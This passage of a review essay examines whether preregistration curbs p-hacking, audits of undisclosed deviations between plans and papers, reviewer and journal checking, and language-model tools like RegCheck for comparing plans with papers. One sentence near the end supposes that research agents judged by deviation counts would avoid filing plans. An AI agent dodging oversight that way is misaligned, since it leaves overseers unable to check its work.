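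The two groups studied different things, which weakens that conclusion. Fifty-one of the 93 preregistered studies (55%) were replications. Nearly a quarter of the ordinary studies used clinical populations, compared with 1% of the preregistered ones. The ordinary papers also dated from as far back as 1912, though this may matter less than it seems, because Schäfer and Schwarz found no correlation between a paper's year and its effect size.

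Preregistration made a much larger difference in studies that compared different groups of people, where the median effect was 0.34 without it and 0.12 with it. In studies that measured the same people under several conditions, the medians were 0.38 and 0.31. Schäfer and Schwarz suggest that the second type has more statistical power, which leaves less room for bias.

Sample size complicates the comparison further. The median ordinary study had 89 participants, and the median preregistered study had 268. A correlation has to reach about 0.21 to be significant at the 5% level with 89 participants, but only 0.12 with 268. If journals mostly publish significant results, the smaller published studies will show larger effects even without p-hacking.

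Researchers also choose which studies to preregister, and this could bias the comparison in either direction. Schäfer and Schwarz point out that researchers might preregister when they expect a small effect, in the hope of getting it published anyway. But preregistered studies are more common in prestigious journals, which may favour well-established experiments with larger effects.

When van den Akker and colleagues matched studies more closely, most of the difference in effect size disappeared. The median effect was 0.28 in preregistered studies and 0.30 in the others. The means were further apart, at 0.29 and 0.36, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Published correlational effect sizes in social and developmental psychology* (2022) also did not find a smaller median effect in preregistered work, but it covered only seven preregistered studies.

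### How much weight the null result can bear

Van den Akker and colleagues had predicted fewer positive results and smaller effects, and found neither. They write that they "did not find robust evidence that preregistration prevents *p*-hacking" or stops researchers from inventing hypotheses after seeing the results. People sometimes cite the group's work in support of preregistration. For example, *A call for preregistration of in vitro research* (2026) cites Kaplan and Irvin and a paper by van den Akker and colleagues for the claim that a registered analysis plan reduces the risk of spurious findings. The group has written several papers on preregistration, and *Preregistration in practice* does not support that claim.

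Preregistered studies were more likely to base their sample size on a power calculation (55% compared with 23%), and their median sample was nearly twice as large (216 participants compared with 116). But careful researchers may be more likely both to preregister and to recruit enough people, so these benefits may not come from preregistration.

The null result is also less precise than the figures of 69% and 68% suggest. Van den Akker and colleagues report a 99% confidence interval for the difference on a logarithmic scale. If the rate of positive results in ordinary studies is 68%, the interval for preregistered studies runs from about 55% to 79%. The data therefore rule out a gap as large as the one Scheel and colleagues found, but they are compatible with a 10-point reduction in positive results.

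A more serious problem is that the team counted results in ways that make a real difference between the two groups harder to see. For each hypothesis in a preregistered study's plan, they took the first matching result in the paper. The other studies had no plans, so the team counted every result that was not a check or an exploratory test. Many of those results were probably minor ones that the authors had no stake in. Counting them would lower the share of positive results in ordinary studies, and the team's 68% is well below the 79% and 96% in the comparisons that looked only at a paper's main or first hypothesis. Meanwhile, planned hypotheses that the authors dropped from the paper did not count against the preregistered studies.

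*Brain Association Studies in 2024* (Wacker, Paul and Scharfenecker, 2026) reviewed 515 studies that looked for links between brain measurements and psychological traits or symptoms, of which only 26 were preregistered. At least one significant link appeared in 97% of the ordinary studies and 81% of the preregistered ones. The preregistered figure falls to 46% (12 of 26) if one counts only studies that reported a significant link that was in the plan and in the predicted direction. Nine other preregistered studies had significant results, but none that they had correctly predicted.

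Readers of the other 489 papers cannot tell planned findings from unplanned ones. Self-selection is still a problem, and 15 of the 26 teams had already collected at least some of their data when they registered. Sample size does not explain the difference, because the medians were almost the same (95 and 101).

### Registration with and without a plan

The best evidence that the content of a preregistration matters comes from economics. *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues) uses 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials published in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021. P-hacking tends to leave a surplus of results just past the significance threshold, so researchers can look for it in the distribution of many results without knowing which individual ones are suspect.

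The distribution was much the same whether or not the researchers had registered the trial. Registered trials for which they had also filed a complete analysis plan showed significantly less evidence of p-hacking. In the version published in 2024, the economists explain that many registrations contain no analysis plan, or too little detail to restrict what researchers do once they have the data.

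This comparison improves on the ones in psychology by separating two things that usually go under the same name, but it doesn't eliminate self-selection. Economists who write a full plan may be more careful in general, or may have larger budgets and less need of a significant result. A distribution of test statistics can reveal selection across a literature, but not whether any particular finding is true.

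In a second example, from parapsychology, Wiseman and Watt compared studies from the strict Edinburgh registry with unregistered studies from the same journals. Researchers found support for 16% of 100 registered hypotheses and 46.6% of 204 unregistered ones. A similar gap appeared in the early registered reports of the *European Journal of Parapsychology*, where the figures were 8.4% and 28.4%.

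Wiseman and Watt argue that the registry's scrutiny of plans explains why they found a difference when van den Akker and colleagues did not. That may be right, but publication bias could also account for some of the difference, just as it could with registered reports. The registry asks researchers to post their results even if no journal publishes them, and Wiseman and Watt counted those results, while their comparison group contained only published papers. Also, only 38 of the registry's 53 confirmatory studies had posted results.

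If psychic abilities don't exist, every supported hypothesis in parapsychology is a false positive, and a perfect system would produce them about 5% of the time. The registered studies supported their hypotheses three times as often. A strict analysis plan only protects against errors that come from choosing the analysis. Wiseman and Watt mention other problems, such as poor randomisation and participants picking up the answer through ordinary senses.

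### How much freedom plans leave open

Most preregistrations are much looser than the ones in Edinburgh. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* (Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues, 2020) scored 105 plans from the Open Science Framework on 29 choices that a researcher could exploit. About half of the plans used an open-ended form with little guidance. The rest used a detailed 26-question form designed for the Preregistration Challenge, in which the Center for Open Science offered $1,000 prizes for publishing preregistered studies. Staff checked that entrants had answered every question but did not judge the quality of the research.

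Each choice received a score from 0, if the plan did not restrict it, to 3, if the plan described it exactly and ruled out any alternative. The median plan averaged 0.57 on the open-ended form and 0.81 on the detailed one. The highest-scoring plan on either form averaged 1.47.

The top score is hard to get because few researchers think to write that they will do only what they have described. Bakker and colleagues acknowledge that their standard was strict, but the plans also do poorly on an easier one. The next table shows how many scored at least 2, which required a description that was specific and open to only one interpretation.

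| Choice | Settled on the open-ended form | Settled on the detailed form |
|---|---|---|
| Which measure of the outcome to use | 62% | 81% |
| Which participants to include | 28% | 35% |
| Which statistical model to fit | 23% | 33% |
| How to deal with outliers | 9% | 23% |
| How to score the outcome measure | 11% | 10% |
| Which criteria to use for judging the result | 2% | 10% |
| When to stop collecting data | 4% | 6% |
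| How to deal with missing data | 0% | 6% |

A researcher whose plan leaves four analysis choices open, with two defensible options for each, can run 16 different analyses without contradicting it. The plans were often unclear even about what the researchers meant to test. Two people coded each plan independently and agreed on the number of hypotheses only 14% of the time.

The detailed form helped most where it asked a direct question. On the open-ended form, 81% of plans didn't mention missing data, compared with 29% on the detailed form, which asked about it. Neither form asked what researchers would do if the data violated the assumptions of their statistical test, and hardly anybody volunteered an answer. Researchers chose which form to use, so some of the difference may reflect who they were. People who wanted to keep their options open could have picked the open-ended form.

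These scores may explain the null result in psychology. Van den Akker and colleagues drew their sample from winners of the Preregistration Challenge and from papers that had earned a preregistration badge from their journals. The prize-winners had used the detailed form, and even that usually left the model, the exclusions and the treatment of outliers partly open. A plan can't prevent p-hacking in choices it doesn't mention. Researchers also depart from the plans they write, which would further weaken the effect of preregistration.

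Research agents can register working code, which would settle most of the choices in the table. In the sample, some human researchers who used the detailed form attached an analysis script, but none who used the open-ended form did.

### The size of the effect

The best estimate of the effect of registration alone is close to zero. The matched comparison in psychology found a difference of one percentage point, in the opposite direction to the one expected, and the economists found no meaningful difference across nearly 16,000 test statistics. The psychology data rule out a reduction of 50 points but are still consistent with one of around 10, and the way the team counted could have hidden some of it.

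Registered reports have 30 to 50 fewer positive results per 100 hypotheses than other studies. This difference is the combined effect of a reviewed plan, a promise to publish and whatever distinguishes the researchers who choose the format. No comparison here isolates the effect of committing to an analysis, which must be smaller than the total unless the other factors worked in the opposite direction.

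A detailed plan without a promise to publish probably falls somewhere in between. The economists' result is the main reason to think that such a plan reduces p-hacking at all, and it comes from researchers who chose to write one. The halving of effect sizes that Schäfer and Schwarz reported probably overstates the effect of preregistration, since the closest matching reduced the difference in medians from 0.20 to 0.02.

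## How often and why researchers depart from their plans

A detailed plan limits p-hacking only if researchers follow it, or at least tell readers where they didn't. Auditors have checked this many times by comparing plans with the finished papers. Most of the studies they examined in detail departed from the plan somewhere, and the authors often didn't mention it.

### Plans beside papers

Most of these audits come from medicine. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (TARG Meta-Research Group, 2023) pooled 89 of them, nearly all on clinical trials or medical reviews. Seventy of the audits checked the primary outcome, covering 6,314 studies. In an estimated 29% to 37% of studies, the primary outcome in the paper differed from the one in the registration or protocol. The researchers had dropped it, added another, swapped it with a secondary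 outcome or measured it at a different time. Secondary outcomes differed in 50% to 75% of studies.

Some of these changes alter the question that a trial answers. One team registered a trial of an ultrasound treatment for tremor, with the severity of complications as the primary outcome and the effect on tremor as a secondary outcome. In the published paper, the primary outcome was the improvement in tremor after three months. Readers of the paper would think that the team had planned from the start to focus on the treatment's benefit rather than its harm.

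Researchers disclosed a change in only 4% to 19% of studies with a changed outcome. That estimate comes from only 620 studies, because most of the audits didn't record disclosure. Many audits also didn't separate studies registered in advance from those registered later. Researchers who register after finishing a study can make the registration match the paper, so including those studies could make deviations look rarer than they are.

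Audits in psychology are smaller but cover more of the plan. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) collected every article that the journal *Psychological Science* had published with a preregistration badge between February 2015 and November 2017. They excluded 11 of the 38 plans because they couldn't tell which document was the final plan or because the plan lacked basic details. They compared the other 27 with the papers on hypothesis, variables, sample size, exclusions, procedure and analysis. Two studies followed their plans on all six points, and one disclosed all of its deviations. The other 24 each had at least one deviation that the paper did not fully disclose.

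The deviations were most common in the exclusion criteria, which differed from the plan in 17 of the 27 studies, and the statistical analysis, which differed in 18. These are also the areas where deviations could do the most damage. *The Potential of Preregistration in Psychology*, a larger audit of 300 psychology studies by van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues, found deviations mainly in exclusions, statistical models and data collection. Researchers kept more closely to their plans for measuring variables.

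A meta-analysis statistically combines the results of several studies, and researchers must make many decisions about which studies to include and how to combine them. In *Preregistration of Psychology Meta-Analyses*, Sandoval-Lentisco, Tortajada and colleagues (2025) checked 23 decisions in each of 100 meta-analyses, drawn at random from the 382 preregistered ones that psychology journals published in 2021. All 100 deviated from their plans. The median number of deviations was nine, and the median number of undisclosed deviations was eight.

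In *Preregistration specificity & adherence*, Heirene, LaPlante and colleagues compared 20 gambling research papers with their plans and found undeclared deviations in 13, with an average of 2.25 per paper across all 20. They chose gambling research partly because the gambling industry often funds it. Claesen and colleagues report that Ofosu and Posner, who audited papers in economics and political science, found that more than a third did not stick to their planned hypotheses. In the same audit, 18% of papers tested hypotheses missing from the plan, and in 82% of those cases the researchers did not disclose it.

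In *A registered report of preregistration practices in studies of electroencephalogram (EEG)*, Clayson, Carbine and colleagues found 385 preregistered studies and registered reports that used EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. Of these, 92 had led to published papers, and only 15 of the 92 had kept fully to their plans, according to The Transmitter's neuroscience newsletter, *Null and Noteworthy*. Some of the other 293 studies were probably unfinished, but comparing plans with papers would not reveal whether researchers had abandoned any because the results were disappointing.

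| Audit | Papers or studies compared | What the auditors checked | Share with at least one deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TARG Meta-Research Group | 6,314, mostly clinical trials | Primary outcome | 29–37% |
| Claesen and colleagues | 27 in psychology | Six parts of the plan | 93% (undisclosed: 89%) |
| Sandoval-Lentisco and colleagues | 100 meta-analyses in psychology | 23 decisions | 100% (undisclosed: 100%) |
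| Heirene and colleagues | 20 on gambling | 32 items | Undisclosed: 65% |
| Clayson and colleagues | 92 using EEG | Eight parts of the plan | 84% |

### Why the rates differ so much

The percentages in the last column are hard to compare because a study counts as deviating if it departs from its plan anywhere, so auditors who check more decisions will find more deviating studies. If researchers change each decision with a probability of 10%, independently of the others, an auditor who checks one decision per study will find a deviation in 10% of studies. Checking six decisions will raise that to 47%, and checking 23 to 91%, even though the researchers follow their plans equally closely.

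The rates are much closer when counted by decision instead of by study. Nine deviations in 23 decisions is 39%, not far from the rate of about a third for primary outcomes in medicine. The EEG papers matched, on average, 60% of the details the researchers had registered, according to The Transmitter.

Field may therefore matter less than the table suggests. The sample size differed from the plan in 26% to 44% of medical studies and in 41% of the 27 psychology studies that Claesen and colleagues examined. Psychologists may depart from their statistical plans more often, since the analysis differed in 67% of the psychology studies and 19% to 52% of the medical ones, but 27 studies are too few to be sure. The TARG Meta-Research Group also compared how often the primary outcome changed in medicine and in other fields. The rate seemed higher outside medicine, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.09),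 and only seven of the audits compared came from other fields.

Auditors also disagree about what counts as a deviation. One plan in the *Psychological Science* sample listed possible predictors and interactions for a regression without saying which model the researchers would fit. Claesen and colleagues recorded no deviation because the specific model reported in the paper was compatible with the plan. Sandoval-Lentisco and colleagues were stricter about gaps, counting an addition whenever a paper mentioned a decision that its plan didn't.

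That rule explains many of their deviations. Only 37% of the plans included a method for detecting publication bias, and 66% of the meta-analyses deviated here, mostly by adding a check that wasn't in the plan. Checking for publication bias is good practice, so some of these additions improved the work, but choosing the method after seeing the data makes p-hacking possible.

Vague plans are hard to deviate from. A researcher who planned only to "exclude outliers" can look at the data, exclude values more than two and a half standard deviations from the mean, and still have followed the plan. A researcher who makes the same choice after seeing the data, but had specified three standard deviations, has deviated, so the more careful planner will look worse in an audit. For about 41% of their scores, Heirene and colleagues couldn't determine whether researchers had followed the plan, because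 the plan, or both the plan and the paper, lacked the necessary information. Their figure of 65% could therefore be too low.

The number of deviations an audit finds can also depend on which version of the plan it uses. Many registries let researchers update a plan, and 62 of the 100 meta-analyses had more than one version. In 35 of those, the researchers had updated the plan after completing the study or submitting the paper. Sandoval-Lentisco and colleagues ignored the late updates and used the last version from before the analysis. If they had used the newest version, they might have found fewer deviations, because researchers could have edited their plans to match what they had done. Of the 89 medical and other audits that TARG pooled, 35 didn't report which version they had used.

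Even careful auditors make mistakes. Claesen and colleagues sent their assessments to the researchers they had audited and changed 14 of 162 after hearing back. In 11 of these, they had recorded an undisclosed deviation and then decided there was none. Heirene and colleagues describe an earlier version of the audit, which checked eight points and found that none of the 27 studies fully followed its plan. Only nine of the audits in the TARG review contacted researchers without also trying to correct the published record, so similar mistakes probably remain in the medical figures.

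TARG tested six characteristics of the audits, including the field, the year and the version of the registration, and none clearly explained why some audits found discrepancies in primary outcomes more often than others. Another similar audit could plausibly find a rate anywhere from 10% to 68%.

It's also unclear whether researchers are getting better at following their plans. Heirene and colleagues found improvement between 2017 and 2020, but van den Akker and colleagues found no change over time in a much larger sample. Simple studies may be easier to plan. In *Best Laid Plans*, a guide to reporting deviations, Willroth and Atherton (2024) looked at the few studies that Claesen and colleagues had found to follow their plans exactly. These tended to extend earlier studies and use fairly simple designs and analyses.

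### Reasons researchers give, and one they don't

Researchers often deviate because the data make the plan unworkable. One category may have too few people to analyse separately, or the data may violate an assumption of the planned test. Other deviations begin with a mistake in the plan. Claesen and colleagues found plans that said "left-skewed" where the authors seem to have meant "right-skewed", or that repeated one study's analysis in place of another's.

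Researchers also make mistakes while carrying out the plan. One team meant to stop at 80 children but accidentally recruited 81, and disclosed the error. In a study of rural life that Willroth and Atherton describe, the plan didn't say whether to treat rurality as a continuous scale or as three categories. The first author ran the models with a continuous scale before realising that the team had intended to use categories. The team reported both analyses, and they led to the same conclusions.

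Reviewers cause some deviations by asking for a different analysis, as several authors told Claesen and colleagues. Researchers may also learn of a better method or think of one themselves. One team had planned to test two outcomes in a single analysis but tested them separately, explaining that the outcomes were not highly correlated and that separate analyses tested its competing hypotheses more directly.

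That change may well have been an improvement. But if either test could count as support, the low correlation that justified separate tests also raised the chance of a false positive, as with the two outcome measures that Simmons and colleagues simulated.

Willroth and Atherton offer a disclosure form that lists reasons for departing from a plan: an oversight in the plan, an error in data collection, unsuitable data, new knowledge, a reviewer's suggestion, or a miscommunication between co-authors. The form doesn't list wanting a significant result, and researchers probably wouldn't select that reason if it did.

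No audit described here counts how many deviations each reason caused. The best direct evidence comes from the 19 authors who replied when Claesen and colleagues contacted them. Their explanations are plausible, but they gave them after auditors had pointed out the deviations, and they may have misremembered their reasons or preferred not to admit some of them. Peter Clayson, who led the EEG audit, told The Transmitter that busy researchers probably don't prioritise reporting small changes. He doesn't think the deviations imply fraud.

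Some authors knew they had deviated from their plan but thought the change too routine to disclose, such as removing duplicate responses from the same internet address. Others may have feared that editors would punish them for deviating. Willroth and Atherton asked 34 psychology editors to imagine a manuscript with a deviation and rate how it would affect their opinion, from 1 (a significant negative impact) to 5 (a significant positive one). The average was 3.3 if the authors had disclosed and explained the deviation, and 1.3 if reviewers had discovered it. Only a fifth of the editors contacted are in the final sample, and those who took part may care more about preregistration than most editors do.

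### Looking for a motive in the results

Auditors can check whether deviations tend to produce significant results, even though they can't observe motives. The TARG Meta-Research Group estimated that 49% to 66% of changes to outcomes favoured statistical significance. If changes made for innocent reasons did so half the time, the desire for a significant result could explain anywhere from none of the changes to about a third of them. The rate for innocent changes may not be half, however, because it depends on how many of the available outcomes were significant.

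TARG also found that studies with changed outcomes were, if anything, less likely to report significant results than studies without them. The ratio between the two groups was somewhere between 0.56 and 1.06. This finding doesn't count against the idea that researchers change outcomes to rescue failed studies.

In a hypothetical set of 100 trials, 50 get a significant result on the planned outcome and keep that outcome. Of the other 50, 30 switch to a different outcome, and 15 of those get a significant result. Half of the trials that switched therefore report a significant result, compared with 50 of the 70 that didn't switch (71%). The ratio is 0.7, even though all 30 trials switched because the result on their planned outcome wasn't significant.

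Financial interest doesn't clearly explain the departures either. Industry-funded trials were less likely than others to have changed outcomes, although their sponsors have an obvious interest in the results. Companies might be more careful because regulators scrutinise their trials, or they might have more staff to keep the documents consistent.

The date of each change would be more informative than the researcher's stated reason, because a change made before anyone saw the outcomes can't have been a response to them. On Willroth and Atherton's form, researchers therefore report whether they made the change before, during or after data collection, and whether they already knew the result of the planned analysis. Human researchers usually have to recall this, but a research agent's trace log could record it automatically.

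### When a deviation makes a test better or worse

Many deviations do no harm. Willroth and Atherton describe a plan to divide participants' ages by ten so the results would show change per decade. The researchers didn't do the division, which changed only the units. An auditor who only counts deviations would give this one the same weight as replacing the primary outcome of a clinical trial. Neither Claesen and colleagues nor Sandoval-Lentisco and colleagues assessed how much the deviations affected the results, so the high percentages they report don't measure how often research is misleading.

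Lakens argues that some deviations improve a test. *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* considers five situations in which researchers might deviate: unforeseen events, errors in the plan, missing information, failed statistical assumptions, and evidence against a background assumption that the test relies on.

One study in the *Psychological Science* audit shows how the same deviation could be either harmless or misleading. As planned, the researchers excluded eight people who had failed a check on the experimental manipulation. They then excluded four more who had clearly ignored the instructions, which left 48 participants. They disclosed the extra exclusions and reported that putting the four people back didn't change any of the results.

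Dropping the people who ignored the task probably improved the test, because their answers provide little information about the hypothesis and add noise that can hide a real effect. If the researchers had identified these people without considering how the exclusions would affect the result, dropping them would not have raised the false-positive rate.

Suppose the researchers wanted to find an effect that didn't exist. They had predicted its direction and were testing whether the average of normally distributed scores differed from zero. A standard two-sided test would give a false positive in that direction 2.5% of the time. If they ran the test with and without four people chosen at random, and reported whichever result was significant, the chance would rise only to about 3%, because the two samples would be nearly identical.

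If they instead looked at everyone's scores and dropped the four that most contradicted the hypothesis, the chance would be roughly 20%. They could still write that four more participants had failed to follow the instructions, and a reader couldn't tell from that sentence how they had chosen the four.

Reporting the result with all 52 people included would expose the problem. But this only works when the researchers have the data for the planned analysis. If they stopped recruiting early because they liked the result, they can't run that analysis because they never tested the remaining participants.

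## Ways of checking a human paper against its plan

Reviewers can ask researchers to put excluded participants back only if they know the paper departs from its plan, and most don't check. *RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which only 34.3% of reviewers for medical journals had examined a trial's registry entry in the previous two years. The psychology editors in Willroth and Atherton's survey said they check about 65% of the time, though they may be more diligent than most.

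### One check, step by step

A reviewer first has to find the plan. For a clinical trial, the best source is a full protocol dated before the trial began, and the registry entry is the fallback. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) looked for such protocols for 67 new trials in leading medical journals and found 29. In psychology, the plan may not be formally registered. *Discrepancy review* (TARG Meta-Research Group, 2022) examined seven manuscripts with plans on the Open Science Framework, and in four cases the plan had only been shared on a project page.

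Next, the reviewer chooses which version of the plan to check the paper against, usually the last one dated before the first participant enrolled. The researchers may have had good reasons to revise earlier versions, and they could have written later ones with some knowledge of the results.

The reviewer then lists what the plan promised and looks for each item in the paper. Cummins and colleagues illustrate this with an invented trial of a weekly drug for type 2 diabetes. HbA1c measures average blood sugar over recent months.

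| Registered | Reported | What the reviewer concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Primary outcome: change in HbA1c by week 24 | Share of patients with HbA1c below 7.0% at week 24 | Undisclosed deviation |
| Exclude patients with a kidney filtration rate below 30 mL/min | Excluded patients below 45 mL/min | Deviation, with no mention of the original threshold |
| 300 participants | 212 of a planned 300, because recruitment was slow | Disclosed deviation |
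| Secondary outcome: change in body weight | Nothing in the main text | Unclear until the reviewer has read the supplement |

Both versions of the primary outcome use the same blood test in the same week, so a tired reviewer could miss the difference. But a drug that moved many patients from just above 7.0% to just below it would look very effective on the reported outcome even if the average hardly changed.

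The reviewer also has to look for outcomes in the paper that the plan never mentioned, and then sort the mismatches into disclosed and undisclosed. Goldacre and colleagues counted a declared change as correct reporting because CONSORT, the standard guideline for reporting trials, allows researchers to change outcomes if they say so and explain why.

### Why the latest entry isn't enough

If researchers have edited a registry entry to match their paper, only older versions of the entry show the change. ClinicalTrials.gov and the German trial register both keep these versions. In *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials* (2023), Holst, Haslberger and colleagues examined them for 1,746 randomised trials that German university medical centres completed between 2009 and 2017 and later published.

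In 23% of the trials, the registered primary outcome changed after the trial had started. In 8% the change was major, meaning the researchers added or dropped a primary outcome, or swapped one with a secondary outcome. In 49 trials, major changes came between the end of the trial and its publication, when the researchers could have known the results. In 36, they came after publication.

Holst and colleagues also compared the entries with the papers for a random sample of 292 trials. The primary outcome had changed in 161 of them, and only two of the papers for those trials mentioned the change. In 41 of the 161, the paper agreed with the latest entry and the change was visible only in the history. A reviewer who checked only the current entry would therefore have missed a quarter of the trials with changes.

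Most of these hidden changes were minor, and some may have been improvements. Holst and colleagues counted even added detail as a minor change, such as when "seizure rate" became "seizure rate as recorded by family members". But in 13 of the 41 trials, the hidden change was major. Trials with industry sponsors changed their entries more often than others, though this may only be because companies have staff to keep entries current.

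Comparing two versions of a registry entry is also easier than comparing an entry with a paper. Holst and colleagues measured how well their reviewers agreed using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.81 for changes within the registry and 0.46 for differences between the registry and the paper, partly because some papers did not identify their primary outcome.

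### Writing to the journals

COMPare tested whether journals would correct the record if someone else did the checking. The team checked every trial that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. One researcher compared each paper with its plan, a second verified the comparison, and a senior academic then repeated it. Checking each trial took one to seven hours.

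The papers correctly reported 76% of their planned primary outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones. They also included 365 outcomes that were not in the plans, an average of 5.4 per trial, without disclosing the additions. Goldacre and colleagues found undeclared discrepancies in 58 of the 67 trials and sent the journal a short, standardised letter about each of those trials.

| Journal | Trials | Planned primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
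|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 2 | 2 (online comments) |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 20 | 0 |

*The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to publish its letters. The *New England Journal* had the best record on primary outcomes, but its papers reported only 47% of their planned secondary outcomes.

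The editors gave various reasons for not acting. The *New England Journal*'s editors replied that interested readers could compare the documents. *JAMA*'s editors thought inaccurate registry entries were more a matter for the people who run the registries. Editors at both journals said they lacked the space to report every planned outcome, although their papers had included unplanned ones. The editors of *Annals* wrote that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship" and that planned outcomes can turn out to be poor ones. They can, but COMPare did not object to changes that the authors declared.

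The *Annals* editors made a better point when they described registry entries as often vague or out of date. A mismatch may therefore reflect a careless entry rather than a switched outcome. For one trial in *Annals*, Goldacre and colleagues found that two registries and a protocol, all from the same period, listed three different sets of outcomes. But a bad entry doesn't excuse the mismatch, because authors with three plans can point to whichever one fits their results.

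Experts also make mistakes when they match a paper's outcomes to its plan. When the *New England Journal* disputed COMPare's assessment of a hepatitis C trial, its editors pointed to a table of virus levels at week 4. Those levels were from the fourth week of treatment, but the planned measurement was four weeks after treatment ended. COMPare knew of two errors of its own among the 756 discrepancies it had recorded. There could be more, since the team learned of those two only through feedback after publishing all its assessments.

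### Checking during peer review

Finding deviations before publication would be better, because the authors could still fix the paper. In *Discrepancy review*, the TARG Meta-Research Group gave journals an extra peer reviewer whose only task was to compare the manuscript with its plan. The group approached 18 journals. Five agreed to take part, and two of those sent a total of 21 manuscripts, mostly on nicotine and tobacco.

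The reviewers began with a checklist of 18 items, such as hypotheses, sample size and missing data. Many plans were too vague for the checklist, and using it was slow. The median review took 105 minutes for a clinical trial registration and 210 minutes for a plan on the Open Science Framework. They then replaced the checklist with eight broader questions about whether the plan was permanent and public, whether the authors might have registered late, and whether the planned hypotheses, groups, outcomes and analyses matched those in the paper. With these questions, the medians fell to 28 and 50 minutes.

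*Discrepancy review* reports that authors rarely disclosed their deviations from their plans. The reviewers considered deviations in hypotheses, outcomes, sample size and analyses the most serious. They also found five manuscripts that reported side analyses from a clinical trial without making clear that these were not the trial's main results. Journals later accepted four of the five, and three of the accepted versions made this clear.

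Twelve of the 21 manuscripts had been published by the end of the study, and their authors had received 59 comments. They fully addressed 31, partly addressed 10 and did not address 17, and the reviewer withdrew the other one. Three papers accounted for 13 of the 17 unaddressed comments, so most authors cooperated and a few largely ignored the process.

Without a comparison group, nobody knows how many of these problems ordinary reviewers would have caught. Some problems also remained after the extra review. Only two of the published papers were the main report of a clinical trial, and both still had an undisclosed deviation in a secondary outcome. The TARG group proposes a randomised trial to measure the effect of the extra review. If the review reduced the share of papers with an undisclosed change to the primary outcome from 33% to 10%, a trial with 49 manuscripts per group would probably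 detect the reduction.

Pairs of reviewers usually identified the same major problems in their written reports, but their ratings of how much the deviations in a submitted manuscript mattered agreed barely more than chance (kappa = 0.05). They usually settled their differences quickly by talking, because one had often noticed something the other had missed. A journal that relied on a single reviewer would lose that benefit.

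### Asking authors to list their deviations

Authors are best placed to know what they changed, so some journals now ask them to list their deviations from the plan. The disclosure form that Willroth and Atherton designed is a table with one row per deviation. Authors classify each deviation, quote the plan's original wording, describe what they did instead and explain how the change affects the interpretation of the results. A separate part of the table covers unregistered steps, which are decisions the plan left open.

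A table can't reveal deviations that the authors missed or chose not to report, so someone still has to compare the paper with its plan. Few journals seem to arrange this. Only 9% of the editors Willroth and Atherton surveyed said their journal instructs reviewers to check for deviations.

*Psychological Science* has adopted the table as part of a wider change. The journal began putting a badge on preregistered papers in 2014 and had awarded 296 badges by the end of 2022. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *When Things Don’t Go According to Plan*, a paper could earn the badge even if its plan contained very little detail. The journal has now dropped the badge and requires authors to state which parts of each study they preregistered and whether they deviated. The editors strongly encourage authors to fill in the table. Editors and reviewers then judge how far the deviations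 and unregistered steps increase the risk of bias.

They are supposed to examine papers without a plan just as closely. Simine Vazire, the editor-in-chief, explained that researchers would otherwise have an incentive not to preregister, since a plan exposes them to criticism that others escape. Overseers who counted deviations would give research agents the same incentive, because an agent that files no plan can't deviate from one.

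### A plan for a different question

In one well-known case, readers compared a paper with its plan after publication. In November 2023, Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues published *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Four laboratories had found 16 new effects and tried to replicate their own and one another's, succeeding in 86% of attempts. Protzko and colleagues credited this to rigorous methods, including large samples and preregistration, and stated that they had preregistered the paper's own analyses.

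Two critics, Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer, went through the project's registered documents. The laboratories had registered plans for the individual experiments, but the critics found no plan for the combined analysis behind the paper's title. The documents described a project about the decline effect, in which findings seem to shrink as researchers repeat an experiment. The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. In its notice, the journal cited the false statements about preregistration and also said that the team had chosen outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data. The authors agreed to the retraction because of the incorrect statements but disputed the other concerns.

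Bak-Coleman and Devezer found the problem by starting from the paper's main claim and looking for the plan that covered it. An editor who checked only whether a plan existed would have missed the problem, because there were plenty of plans.

### Language models as checkers

Much of this work is finding matching passages in two long documents, which language models can do quickly. RegCheck, a free tool from Cummins and colleagues, lets the user choose the items to compare, such as the primary outcome or the exclusion criteria. It splits both documents into short passages and retrieves the ones closest in meaning to each item. A language model then compares the passages and returns a verdict of deviation, no deviation or insufficient evidence. RegCheck quotes the relevant text so the user can check the verdict.

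Anyone can paste a plan and a paper into a chatbot instead, but Cummins and colleagues warn that small differences in wording can change the answer. They cite a 2023 experiment in which adding or removing a colon in the requested format changed accuracy on a classification task by up to 76 percentage points. When a chatbot answers several questions at once, a mistake about the hypotheses may also affect its assessment of the analyses. RegCheck uses a fixed procedure and by default assesses each item separately. Users can also run it entirely on their own computers, which matters for confidential manuscripts.

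RegCheck has no published accuracy figures yet. Its developers say that it has often caught deviations they had overlooked, but they advise users to verify everything. They are comparing its verdicts with those of human raters and want it to agree with people at least as well as people agree with one another. That standard may be low, because human raters agree poorly on some of these questions. The developers also plan to test it on artificial papers with known, deliberately inserted deviations.

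The best measurements so far come from a related task, comparing the outcomes first registered on ClinicalTrials.gov with those in the latest entry, where researchers post their results. *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration* (Ying, Ninan and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI models to do this and tested the method on 150 trials that people had also assessed. The method found 96% of the outcomes that researchers had dropped, 98% of those they had added, and every switch between primary and secondary. Among outcomes in both versions, it caught 97% of the changed definitions, and 95% of the definition changes it flagged were real.

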